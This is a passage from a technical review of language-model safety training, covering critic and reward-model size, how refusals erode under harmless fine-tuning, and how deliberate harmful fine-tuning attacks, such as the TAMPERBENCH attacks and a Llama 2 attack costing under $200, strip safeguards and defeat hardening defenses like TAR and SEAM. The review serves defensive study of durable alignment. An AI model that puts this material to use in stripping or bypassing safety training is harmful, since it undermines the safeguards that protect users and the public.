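Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested how small a critic can be. A 0.6-billion-parameter critic helped an 8-billion-parameter policy improve at mathematics, but less than a full-size critic did. A 1.7-billion-parameter critic could also guide the 8-billion-parameter policy but failed with a 14-billion-parameter one. A single critic needed 4 billion parameters to guide the larger policy.

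Two small critics worked better than one, provided they learned different things. Critics that start from the same pretrained model and train on the same data make nearly identical predictions, so averaging them gains little. Liu and colleagues therefore split the answers to each prompt between the two critics and averaged their predictions. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could then guide the 14-billion-parameter policy, and peak memory was about 20 percent lower than with a full-size critic. Adding more critics brought no comparable gain. The full method also ignores tokens on which the critics agree most closely, so using two critics doesn't fully explain its results.

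Liang and colleagues improved small critics by giving them more information. When the critic evaluates an answer, it also receives two other answers to the same prompt, each labeled correct or incorrect. If all the other answers are wrong, it also receives the correct final answer. The policy receives none of this information, so it doesn't need it after training. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition mathematics problems.

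| Critic | 4B policy (%) | 8B policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same size as the policy | 43.5 | 47.9 |
| With extra information, same size | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| With extra information, 0.6B or 1.7B | 47.8 | 49.9 |

The small critics (0.6 billion parameters for the smaller policy and 1.7 billion for the larger) beat ordinary full-size ones, so a critic's size matters less than how well it predicts the reward. Most of the advantage disappeared without the labels.

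These experiments concern reasoning, not safety. Refusal training may be easier for a critic, because the first few words often show whether a model will refuse, while a long calculation can go wrong near the end. Ambiguous requests would be harder for a small critic, which might not detect the danger. Extra information would also be less reliable in safety training, because the labels would usually have to come from the reward model and repeat its mistakes.

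"Critic" can also mean a model that writes or scores critiques of answers, as in training on AI feedback. Its errors can affect what the policy learns, as a reward model's can. There appear to be no safety studies that vary only the size of this model. Shewale and colleagues tested quantization in language models that choose the better of two answers. Plain rounding to 4 bits changed 37.6 percent of the choices made by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6.4 percent of those made by a 7-billion-parameter one. A small, heavily quantized judge could therefore give quite different feedback from the model a team originally tested.

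### Expected effects on durability

None of these studies directly tested whether the finished policies' behavior would last through further training. A small critic should matter least, because it leaves the training objective unchanged unless $\lambda$ is well below 1.

A weak reward model could make safety training less durable in two ways. If it consistently scores one stock refusal slightly higher than the others, long training will concentrate the policy on that refusal, and Huang and colleagues found that safety based on a narrow range of refusals wears off faster. If the team stops training early to avoid over-optimization, the model may pass safety tests but still be close to complying with harmful requests, so a small later change could make it comply.

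Quantizing a reward model with at least 4 billion parameters should have a smaller effect, because quantization mostly changes close decisions, and the choice between refusing and helping with a plainly harmful request is rarely close. The experiment proposed for testing the theories could also test these expectations if it varied only the reward model or only the critic.

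## How much safety survives later harmless fine-tuning

Developers often train an aligned model further, for example on customer service dialogues or medical questions, and its refusals can weaken even if none of the new data is harmful. Qi and colleagues saw this in Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose alignment ended with PPO. Its attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent to 13.6 percent after ten updates on database queries, and to 22.1 percent after ten updates on dialogue summaries. Harmless training can therefore weaken refusals even after full RLHF. It is harder to tell whether the substitutes do worse, because the outcome also depends on the safety data and how the later training is done.

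### Collapse after 100 examples

A much steeper loss appears in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, from September 2026. The team started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used supervised fine-tuning to make two safer versions of each, one with 256 safety examples and one with 10,000. None of the safer versions complied with any request in HEx-PHI, a set of harmful test requests. The team then trained every model on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, changing either all the weights or only LoRA adapters. These are the attack success rates, averaged over two runs:

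| Model | Before (%) | All weights, 100 examples (%) | All weights, 5,000 (%) | LoRA, 100 (%) | LoRA, 5,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
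| Qwen2.5, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

When the later training changed all the weights, 100 examples damaged safety about as much as 5,000. LoRA did far less damage with few examples, but the damage grew with more data. These experiments used LoRA only for the later training, so they don't show whether safety installed with LoRA lasts.

The team's DPO-aligned Llama 3.1 model went from zero to 67.0 percent after 100 examples and was barely worse after 5,000, at 67.9 percent. The 100-example figure is between those of the two supervised versions, and the team suggests that fragility doesn't depend on the alignment algorithm. But they didn't test RLHF with PPO, so their results can't show whether full RLHF would have kept more of the model's safety.

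Other skills declined less. Llama models trained on science questions fell from 90.9 to 77.4 percent accuracy after fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, and Qwen models fell from 96.1 to 91.4 percent.

### Curvature and the last layer

The team explains the collapse through the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights. If $\Delta$ is a small weight change and $F$ is the Fisher matrix for harmful prompts, the model's predictions on those prompts shift by about

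$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\,\Delta$$

The eigenvalues of $F$ measure the curvature in different directions. A step of length 0.1 along a direction with an eigenvalue of 200 shifts the predictions by a KL divergence of 1. The same step along a direction with an eigenvalue of 2 shifts them by 0.01.

Before the extra safety training, the steepest direction accounted for 49 percent of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27 percent for science questions, so refusals seem to depend on fewer directions. The safety training then reduced the steepest curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it rose again in the last layers. In one matrix of the final layer, it rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions. The team concludes that the model still represents a request as harmful, but that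 fine-tuning disrupts the link between that representation and a refusal.

Part of this pattern may reflect how they estimated curvature. They used the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which is close to zero when a model is almost certain to refuse and grows as it becomes less certain. The flattening and later steepening could therefore result from the change in behavior rather than cause it. The location of the steepening, near the output, is more informative.

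To test for a cause, the team used activation patching at the point where the model chooses the first token of its answer. They defined a margin $m$ as the highest score of any refusal token minus the highest score of any compliance token. They then ran the collapsed model, replaced its activations after one layer with those of the aligned model, and calculated

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\mathrm{patched}} - m_{\mathrm{collapsed}}}{m_{\mathrm{aligned}} - m_{\mathrm{collapsed}}}$$

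If the collapsed model had a margin of −4 and the aligned model a margin of 6, a patch that raised the collapsed model's margin to 1 would close half the gap, an effect of 50 percent. The measured effect of patching the final layer was 96.9 percent, and the reverse patch stopped the aligned model from favoring refusal.

This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only a normalization step and the output matrix follow the final layer, so copying that layer's activations copies nearly the whole prediction. The token scores at intermediate layers give a better clue. In the collapsed model, the scores for refusal tokens still rose, but those for compliance tokens rose earlier and ended up higher.

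Refusals were also easy to restore. After the collapse caused by training on 100 examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. After training on 5,000, it took 50. Making each answer begin with a fixed apology, without any training, lowered the rate from 85.7 to 34.9 percent for the Llama model with 256 safety examples and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent for the one with 10,000. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise concludes that fine-tuning moves safety behavior to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it.

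The apology is weak evidence for this, because Qi and colleagues found that even a base model mostly refuses once its answer begins with an apology. The ten examples are better evidence, but a proper test would also include giving them to a model that had never learned to refuse. The repair is useful to a team fine-tuning its own model, whatever the explanation. The team would need to check separately for needless refusals, since tests of general knowledge wouldn't reveal them.

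### Gentler training and better data

The later training in this study was harsh enough to damage the models' general ability. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test where guessing scores about 25 percent, the released Llama model fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent after 100 examples and to 28.0 percent after 5,000. Few developers would release such a model. But the Qwen models lost only 3 to 5 points after 100 examples, yet they complied with 64 to 72 percent of harmful requests, so a general loss of ability can't fully explain the loss of safety.

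The training settings may explain much of it. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. With common settings, the model's attack success rate was 16.0 percent. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and related settings lowered it to 4.6 percent and slightly raised the model's score for following instructions, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. They describe one learning rate as high enough to push a model off course early in training, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* used that rate when changing all the weights.

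Tuning also lowered the rate for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 63.5 percent to 13.3 percent. It helped less against jailbreaks, which succeeded against the tuned Llama model 48.9 percent of the time, down from 57.5 percent before tuning. Two alternatives that take less compute worked about as well as tuning on plain requests. LoRA gave a rate of 3.7 percent, and keeping a running average of the weights during training gave 2.7 percent.

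Choosing settings for a realistic task can have a similar effect. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models with LoRA and kept the version of each that was most accurate on the new task. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 5.1 percent of unsafe prompts before training and to between 3.6 and 7.8 percent afterward, depending on whether the task was mathematics, science or reading comprehension. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered, so a study that stops training early may measure a model when it is close to its least safe.

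A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters seemed much less safe after training on a multiple-choice test, with the share of its replies judged unsafe rising from 6.8 to 35.8 percent. But models trained on this test often answered harmful requests with a single letter too, and the safety judge labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Results also depended on the test prompts. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had already found that safety scores varied surprisingly widely after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A difference of a few points between two alignment methods could easily come from such details.

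The choice of harmless data also affects how much safety survives. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites an experiment by Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson in which fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples led to an attack success rate of 13 percent, while 100 selected ones led to more than 70 percent. By contrast, *DataShield* (2026) reports that training on the 1,000 examples it rated least risky left models safer than they had been before. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA, another instruction dataset, caused almost no loss of safety under settings in which Dolly and Alpaca reduced it.

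*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) attributes such differences to harmless examples pushing the weights step by step toward directions associated with danger, some examples more than others. But avoiding the worst examples isn't enough when the training is harsh. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on 100 random examples took the released Llama model to 76.2 percent in this comparison, while two methods of choosing the examples that conflicted least with safety gave 52.7 and 66.7 percent.

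### Stock refusals and natural ones

Developers can also try to make the original safety training last longer. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that stock refusals are fragile because they are unlike everything else a model writes. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among responses to ordinary requests appeared about 1 percent of the time. A model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as it learned to answer every harmful prompt with the same unrelated sentence. The fixed refusal produced gradients about eight times as large as those from responses written for the specific request, and the unrelated sentence produced gradients about seven times as large.

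To test whether natural refusals last longer, they trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. They paired the harmful instructions with one of three kinds of response: stock refusals, the usual responses of an instruction-tuned model, or natural responses that explain what is wrong with the request and redirect the user. They call the last approach NEST. They then trained all the models on 10,000 more ordinary instructions. The last column below shows the share of responses that were not harmful after this training, divided by the share before it.

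| Model | Responses used in safety training | Harmful before (%) | Harmful after (%) | Safety kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 | 50 |
| | Usual responses | 46.5 | 63.8 | 68 |
| | Natural responses | 28.8 | 58.7 | 58 |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 | 18 |
| | Usual responses | 18.3 | 73.2 | 33 |
| | Natural responses | 10.5 | 70.1 | 33 |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock refusals | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35 |
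| | Usual responses | 37.7 | 68.7 | 50 |
| | Natural responses | 35.1 | 60.6 | 61 |

Stock refusals did worst on every measure in the table. Natural responses led to the lowest final rates of harmful answers, 16 to 19 points below stock refusals but only 3 to 8 points below the usual responses of an instruction-tuned model. Part of that smaller gap exists because the models trained on natural responses started out safer. Only the Llama model clearly kept more of its safety with natural responses than with the usual ones. After the later fine-tuning, all nine models gave harmful answers to most of the test prompts.

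The advantage also appeared when the later training was on grade-school mathematics. The Llama model trained on stock refusals refused 60.6 percent of harmful requests before this training and 16.2 percent after, while the one trained on natural responses went from 67.7 to 34.2 percent. Here the gap widened from 7 to 18 points. The team continued training the same LoRA adapters that held the safety behavior, an approach de la Fuente and Conmy found to be the most damaging.

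In the DPO comparison, the baseline used the safe and unsafe responses already in a public dataset rather than stock refusals. For NEST, the model being trained wrote 50 candidate responses to each prompt, and the team used scoring models to choose a safe and helpful one as the preferred response.

| Model | Pairs | Harmful after DPO (%) | Harmful after later training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Public dataset | 0.1 | 75.4 |
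| | NEST | 0.2 | 71.3 |
| Alpaca | Public dataset | 66.3 | 86.8 |
| | NEST | 58.1 | 84.4 |
| Vicuna | Public dataset | 7.6 | 48.5 |
| | NEST | 3.5 | 45.8 |

The Mistral models allow the fairest comparison of durability because they were almost equally safe before the later training. The gain there was modest, about 4 points. For Alpaca and Vicuna, the final rates were lower, but the advantage was no larger than it had been before the later training. NEST also changed who wrote the answers, so even the Mistral gain may not be due to natural wording alone.

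Zhang and colleagues checked several other explanations for their results. In the Llama experiment, models trained on natural responses refused harmless but sensitive questions about as often as those trained on stock refusals (9.6 against 9.2 percent). The models trained on natural responses also gave fewer answers with usable harmful detail overall, though slightly more with a high level of detail (5.2 against 4.0 percent). The team proposed that safety training should last longer when it uses responses that are more probable under the original model, but the correlation across all the models and types of response was only 0.28. The variety and specificity of the responses probably matter too, which would agree with Huang and colleagues' results for narrow sets of refusals.

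Zhang and colleagues also tried refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer, the method Qi and colleagues had used to deepen the safety of Llama-2-Chat. In eight of nine comparisons, models trained this way were less safe after later fine-tuning than models trained on ordinary refusals of the same type. Unlike Llama-2-Chat, these base models had no earlier safety training, so the harmful openings may have taught them to start giving harmful answers.

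### The objective of the later training

Changing the loss used in later training could protect refusals without changing the original alignment. In *Objective Matters* (January 2026), Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues compared six objectives, all with LoRA. Four were SFT, DPO, SFT with a KL penalty, and conditional training, which puts a control token before each prompt. The other two were ORPO, which combines SFT with a comparison between a better and a worse answer, and inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behavior to some training prompts. These requests are meant to make the model associate bad behavior with being asked for it and avoid it otherwise.

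The training objectives led to similar attack success rates with up to 50,000 tokens of training, but at 200,000 tokens and above, models trained with SFT and DPO became more vulnerable to jailbreaks. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 8.7 percent with ORPO and 9.3 percent with inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting is more attractive for most teams because the model's accuracy on mathematics was 73.5 percent with it, compared with 60.0 percent with ORPO.

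The averages over all training lengths are less clear. On mathematics, ORPO had the lowest average rate, 6.8 percent, compared with 8.5 for SFT and 9.1 for DPO. SFT with a KL penalty had the highest, 11.5 percent, although Vennemeyer and colleagues describe it as protective at large budgets. On the other three tasks, every method averaged between 10.8 and 12.4 percent, with overlapping margins of error.

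DPO and ORPO also had an advantage over SFT, because their rejected answers included unsafe ones. That makes ORPO's result less surprising and DPO's more disappointing. The study gives some reason to avoid long runs of plain SFT, but the choice of objective made much less difference than the learning rate did in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

Online reinforcement learning may be a gentler way to add skills. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. They model a response as following one of several paths, each with its own chance of being correct and of being safe. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each path by $w = e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the path's chance of success.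 The change in safety $S$ then satisfies

$$|\Delta S| \le \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where $s$ is the chance that the path is safe. Suppose a model follows two paths equally often, one safe 90 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. If the second path is more often correct and its weight is three times as large, overall safety falls from 80 to 75 percent. If success and safety are unrelated, safety doesn't change.

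This argument describes only the optimal answers to prompts that the objective covers, whereas harmless fine-tuning usually weakens refusals to prompts that never appear in training. The network uses the same weights for both, so training on some prompts can change its answers to others. The theorem doesn't limit that effect, which makes the experiments more important than the theory. Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful prompts and report that training with verifiable rewards maintained or improved safety while improving reasoning. Their supervised comparison models were public models trained on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. The result does fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that online training causes less forgetting.

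### Decisions that resist change

Some trained behaviors are much harder to change than refusals. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) had two models decide whether to remove or allow health claims and posts that might contain hate speech. They first recorded each model's decisions without a policy. They then gave it a more lenient or a stricter policy, either in the system prompt or through LoRA training on examples, and counted how often it changed decisions that they treated as conflicting with the policy. They call the failure to change alignment inertia. The table shows how often the models changed their decisions with each method.

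| Policy | Llama 3.1, prompt (%) | Llama 3.1, LoRA (%) | Mistral, prompt (%) | Mistral, LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health claims, more lenient | 69.4 | 33.1 | 80.0 | 59.0 |
| Health claims, stricter | 10.2 | 45.2 | 67.4 | 49.5 |
| Hate speech, more lenient | 50.9 | 60.6 | 73.4 | 64.0 |
| Hate speech, stricter | 48.0 | 21.3 | 58.1 | 11.6 |

In six of the eight comparisons, LoRA training changed fewer decisions than a system prompt did. For three of those six, the team had about 520 training examples instead of the planned 1,500, and in most of the lenient health set's examples, the decision was to remove the claim.

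The low figures for the stricter hate speech policy may also be misleading, because some of the apparent resistance may be the model applying the policy correctly. After LoRA training, Llama changed its decision on 75 percent of the hateful posts and 79 percent of the offensive posts it had previously allowed, but on only 5 percent of posts labeled as neither. A policy against slurs and offensive language gives no obvious reason to remove those posts.

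Even so, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose refusals collapsed after 100 ordinary examples, kept many of its moderation decisions after training meant to change them. The experiments tested different behaviors, and the moderation study used only LoRA, so they aren't directly comparable. But judging health claims also draws on knowledge from pretraining, which refusing requires much less. If that's why the moderation decisions lasted, it would fit the elasticity theory of Ji and colleagues, in which behavior learned from more data is harder to dislodge. Barreto and colleagues didn't test refusals or compare alignment methods, so their study can't show which kind of alignment lasts longer.

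### How much the alignment method matters

In these experiments, how the later fine-tuning was done made the largest difference to how much safety survived. For the Llama model trained on 10,000 safety examples, later fine-tuning on 100 examples with LoRA adapters instead of all the weights cut the final attack success rate by 49 points. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, better settings for the later fine-tuning cut Qwen's rate by 50 points. Compared with stock refusals, natural responses lowered the final rate of harmful answers by 16 to 19 points under SFT, but NEST lowered it by only 2 to 4 points under DPO.

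The amount of safety data had a less predictable effect. After all weights were trained on 100 ordinary examples, the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples had a rate 26 points lower than the one with 256, but the gap for Qwen was only 5 points. The Llama model with 256 extra safety examples started out safer than the released model but was less safe after later training on either 100 or 5,000 examples, both with all weights and with LoRA. Both Qwen models with extra safety data were also less safe than the released one after LoRA training on 5,000 examples.

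This may be because the extra training replaced the developer's more varied refusals with a narrower set, though the researchers didn't test that explanation. When a small team adds safety data to a released model, a perfect safety score right afterward is weak evidence that the safety behavior will survive later fine-tuning.

There is little evidence on whether the alignment method itself matters. The DPO model's 67.0 percent falls between the two SFT models' 59.6 and 85.7 percent, so changing the amount of SFT data mattered more than switching to DPO. The comparison isn't exact, because DPO used preference pairs and different training settings.

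The closest comparison for full RLHF is Kim and colleagues' tests of three released models. After training on Dolly with common settings, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta aligned with PPO, had an attack success rate of 16.0 percent, compared with 63.5 percent for the Qwen model and 49.0 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Phi-3 model. We would expect this result if safety training with full RLHF held up better under later fine-tuning. But the Llama model is more than twice as large as the other two, and the three companies used different data and different amounts of safety training. Better fine-tuning settings also lowered the Qwen model's rate by about as much as the rates differed between models.

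## How released models hold up against deliberate fine-tuning attacks

Anyone who can download a model's weights can train the model to comply with harmful requests. Research on such attacks mostly tests models that large companies spent heavily to align, and people tend to assume that this alignment is robust. If a cheap attack can undo expensive alignment too, then its success against a model aligned with LoRA or DPO is no evidence against those methods in particular.

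### Full RLHF undone for under $200

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples could undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had not released the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but customers could fine-tune it through the company's service.

The same year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish attacked all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). Meta had put these models through RLHF and extensive red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers so that developers can train against them. With one GPU and less than $200, they cut the 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1 percent on two sets of harmful requests. Its scores on two tests of general ability held up.

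The attack used LoRA on quantized weights only to remove the refusals, which came from full RLHF. Full RLHF evidently doesn't make safety behavior expensive to remove. Without the same attack on a model aligned by a cheaper method, we can't tell whether removing that model's refusals would have cost $200 or $20.

### Nine attacks on 21 models

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 models with public weights and up to 8 billion parameters. Two of the attacks fine-tune on harmless data only, and one alters internal activations instead of weights. They measured harm with StrongREJECT scores, which run from 0 to 1.

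An attacker can choose among many training setups, so the team searched over them for every pair of model and attack. They kept the setup with the highest harmfulness score among those that reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10 percent of its starting value. For example, a model that started at 45 percent could fall no lower than 40.5 percent.

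Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defenses had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. LoRA attacks averaged 0.81 across the models and attacks on all weights averaged 0.82, so limited computing power is hardly an obstacle. In a smaller test, size didn't protect models either. The same kind of LoRA attack raised the score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and that of the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83, perhaps because a more capable model gives more useful harmful answers once it stops refusing.

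The cap on lost accuracy matters because StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so a badly damaged model can score high even if its instructions are useless. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the cap and trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B for the highest possible harmfulness score, the model's accuracy fell from 59 to 18 percent.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues similarly argue for judging safety together with capability, though they studied only harmless fine-tuning. They point out that the published results for two highly cited methods of preserving safety during LoRA training are hard to compare, because they differ in the layers adapted, the rank, the length of training, the test questions and the judge. They propose tuning each method for accuracy on a real task before measuring safety. Otherwise a judge may score lost ability as lost safety, as theirs did with the single-letter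 answers.

### What differences between model families can't show

Hossain and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions, and the results do not consistently show that alignment leaves lasting resistance. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained versions appeared more resistant. Across the malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.84 and the post-trained version 0.76, and the other sizes followed the same pattern. The 4B model's worst-case scores were closer, at 0.89 and 0.85. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained versions scored higher than the base versions, clearly at 1 billion parameters and only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

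Part of this has little to do with refusal. The attacked Llama models refused about equally often with and without Meta's post-training, but the post-trained ones wrote better answers, which raised their scores. In Qwen3, the post-trained models refused more often and wrote worse answers. Mistral-7B is a more extreme case. Before any attack, its base version scored 0.31 and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.64, probably because the base model was bad at following any instructions.

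The 0.08 gap between model families does not show that the sturdier family's alignment method made it sturdier. Hossain and colleagues describe the Llama models as having had substantial safety training, but the details for Qwen and Mistral are unknown. The families also differ in their original training data, in the amount and style of their safety data, and in how capable the finished models are, and any of these differences could produce the gap.

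The comparison wouldn't settle the question about full RLHF even if companies published everything, because expensive recipes such as Llama 3's can include DPO. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers would need to compare equally safe copies of one base model trained with different methods, as in the experiment proposed for testing the theories.

### The ceiling effect

Such an experiment could still fail to find a difference if the attack were too strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's harmfulness after training on $n$ harmful examples is

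$$H(n) = 0.85\,\big(1 - e^{-n/\tau}\big)$$

where $\tau$ measures how well its safety holds up. Model A has a $\tau$ of 50 and model B has a $\tau$ of 200, so B takes four times as much training to undo. After 1,000 examples, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.84, and they look equally fragile. After 50 examples, A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.19.

This is a ceiling effect. Once an attack has removed nearly all refusals from every model, the final scores can't show how the models differed in the effort the attack took. Hossain and colleagues searched for the best attack setup against each model, which pushes the scores toward the ceiling. Their benchmark is a good way to test whether any model is safe to release on the assumption that nobody can undo its training, but it is a poor way to rank alignment methods by durability.

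Their follow-up shows that a strong attack can hide a defense's benefit against weaker ones. They tuned two defenses against a much weaker attack that used less training and far fewer harmful examples. Tuning the Booster defense lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, every tuned combination of model and defense scored at least 0.82.

The effort a fine-tuning attack takes is hard to measure fairly. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers tested the defenses, the best lasted several hundred steps.

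Needing 400 harmful examples instead of 100 to undo a model's safety training is a small nuisance to a determined attacker who has the weights. The difference matters more to a company that screens what customers upload to its fine-tuning service, because a larger set of harmful examples is easier to spot. It also matters when a few bad examples accidentally slip into an otherwise innocent dataset.

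### Which methods remove safety and which restore it

The training method also affects how easily an attacker can remove a model's safety behavior and how easily a defender can restore it. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both on four released chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using DPO, ORPO and four kinds of supervised fine-tuning that train only small add-ons to the model, including LoRA and QLoRA.

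ORPO, which adds a comparison to SFT, removed safety most effectively. LoRA needed the least data, and 13 examples were enough to make two of the models much less safe. Google's Gemma 2 resisted every method except ORPO.

To restore safety, the team trained the damaged models on a public preference dataset. The table shows the resulting change in Llama 3.1's share of unsafe answers, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model became safer.

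| Safety removed with | Restored with SFT (LoRA) | Restored with DPO | Restored with ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (LoRA) | −31 | 0 | −32 |
| SFT (QLoRA) | −26 | +2 | −28 |
| SFT (AdaLoRA) | −35 | −76 | −35 |
| DPO | +5 | −37 | −2 |
| ORPO | −34 | −76 | −38 |

Zhang and colleagues call DPO the best method for restoring safety, and its best results are far ahead of the other methods'. But DPO restored no safety when the attacker had used LoRA or QLoRA, which are among the tools attackers are most likely to use. It also lowered the model's average score on general tests by 4 to 12 points out of 100, with the largest drop in one of the cases where it restored no safety.

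The paper doesn't explain the exception. LoRA may have made harmful answers so probable that DPO could raise the safe answer's probability relative to the harmful one's, as its loss requires, without making the safe answer the more likely of the two. The developers of Manacá, the small Portuguese model, saw DPO fail in a similar way on a model that strongly tended to comply.

Adding safety data to a released model that is already safe can make it less safe, as happened with Gemma 2. The researchers gave Gemma the same restorative training after the five methods that had failed to make it unsafe. Supervised training with LoRA then raised the share of unsafe answers by 9 to 25 percentage points, and ORPO raised it by 19 to 40. In many preference datasets, the preferred answer is only the less harmful of two, so a model that would have refused may learn to answer.

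The team also used ORPO to alternately remove and restore Llama 3.1's safety behavior over five rounds. Later attacks left the model less unsafe than earlier attacks had, and later repairs left it less safe than earlier repairs had. The model also lost a modest amount of general ability. Like Huang and colleagues' experiments on repeated alignment, these results suggest that fine-tuning in either direction has effects that the next round doesn't fully erase.

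Zhang and colleagues left RLHF out because of its cost, so their ranking covers only the cheap methods, and only as ways to change models that companies had already aligned. It doesn't show whether refusals originally trained with DPO are harder to remove than those trained with PPO.

### Models hardened against fine-tuning

Some researchers try to make a model's weights resistant to fine-tuning attacks before release. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates a short harmful fine-tuning run at each training step, measures how harmful the attacked copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the copy would still tend to refuse. A separate loss term is meant to preserve ordinary abilities.

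A defense called SEAM instead makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. It trains the weights so that the gradient for learning harmful answers and the gradient for learning ordinary ones point in opposite directions, by minimizing

$$\cos\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}},\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}\big)$$

If this cosine is −0.5, a small step toward harmful answers raises the ordinary loss half as fast as the step of the same length that raises it fastest. An attacker would then get a compliant but useless model.

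Hossain and colleagues tested five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the defenses' inventors. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any attack, TAR scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model and roughly 10 percent for guessing. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from incorrect answers. Some of TAR's lower harmfulness may therefore be due to the model becoming worse at answering anything.

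A defense called CRL kept the model's accuracy but barely changed its worst-case score of 0.87. It did help against harmless fine-tuning, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26. Protecting against harmless fine-tuning may be a more realistic goal for a defense than stopping a determined attacker.

The team also applied seven defenses to three models, using the settings their inventors recommend. Four left the average score under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended model's score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' accuracy to 7–9 percent, no better than guessing, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

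Attackers can bypass some of these defenses without fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simple attacks without training succeeded against TAR and SEAM between 16 and 96 percent of the time, depending on the model and the test. They argue that harmful fine-tuning mostly removes refusals and teaches little new, because the model learned the harmful knowledge in pretraining. A defense that blocks further learning leaves that knowledge available to anyone who finds another way around the refusals. Adding a defense against one of the simple attacks lowered the success rates by 10 to 20 percent.

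### Are narrow changes easier to undo?

If methods differ in the effort needed to undo them, one explanation could be how much of the model they change. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, propose this after testing their own method. HARC builds on the finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. The method trains LoRA adapters to activate both directions together on harmful requests, with the loss

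$$\max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

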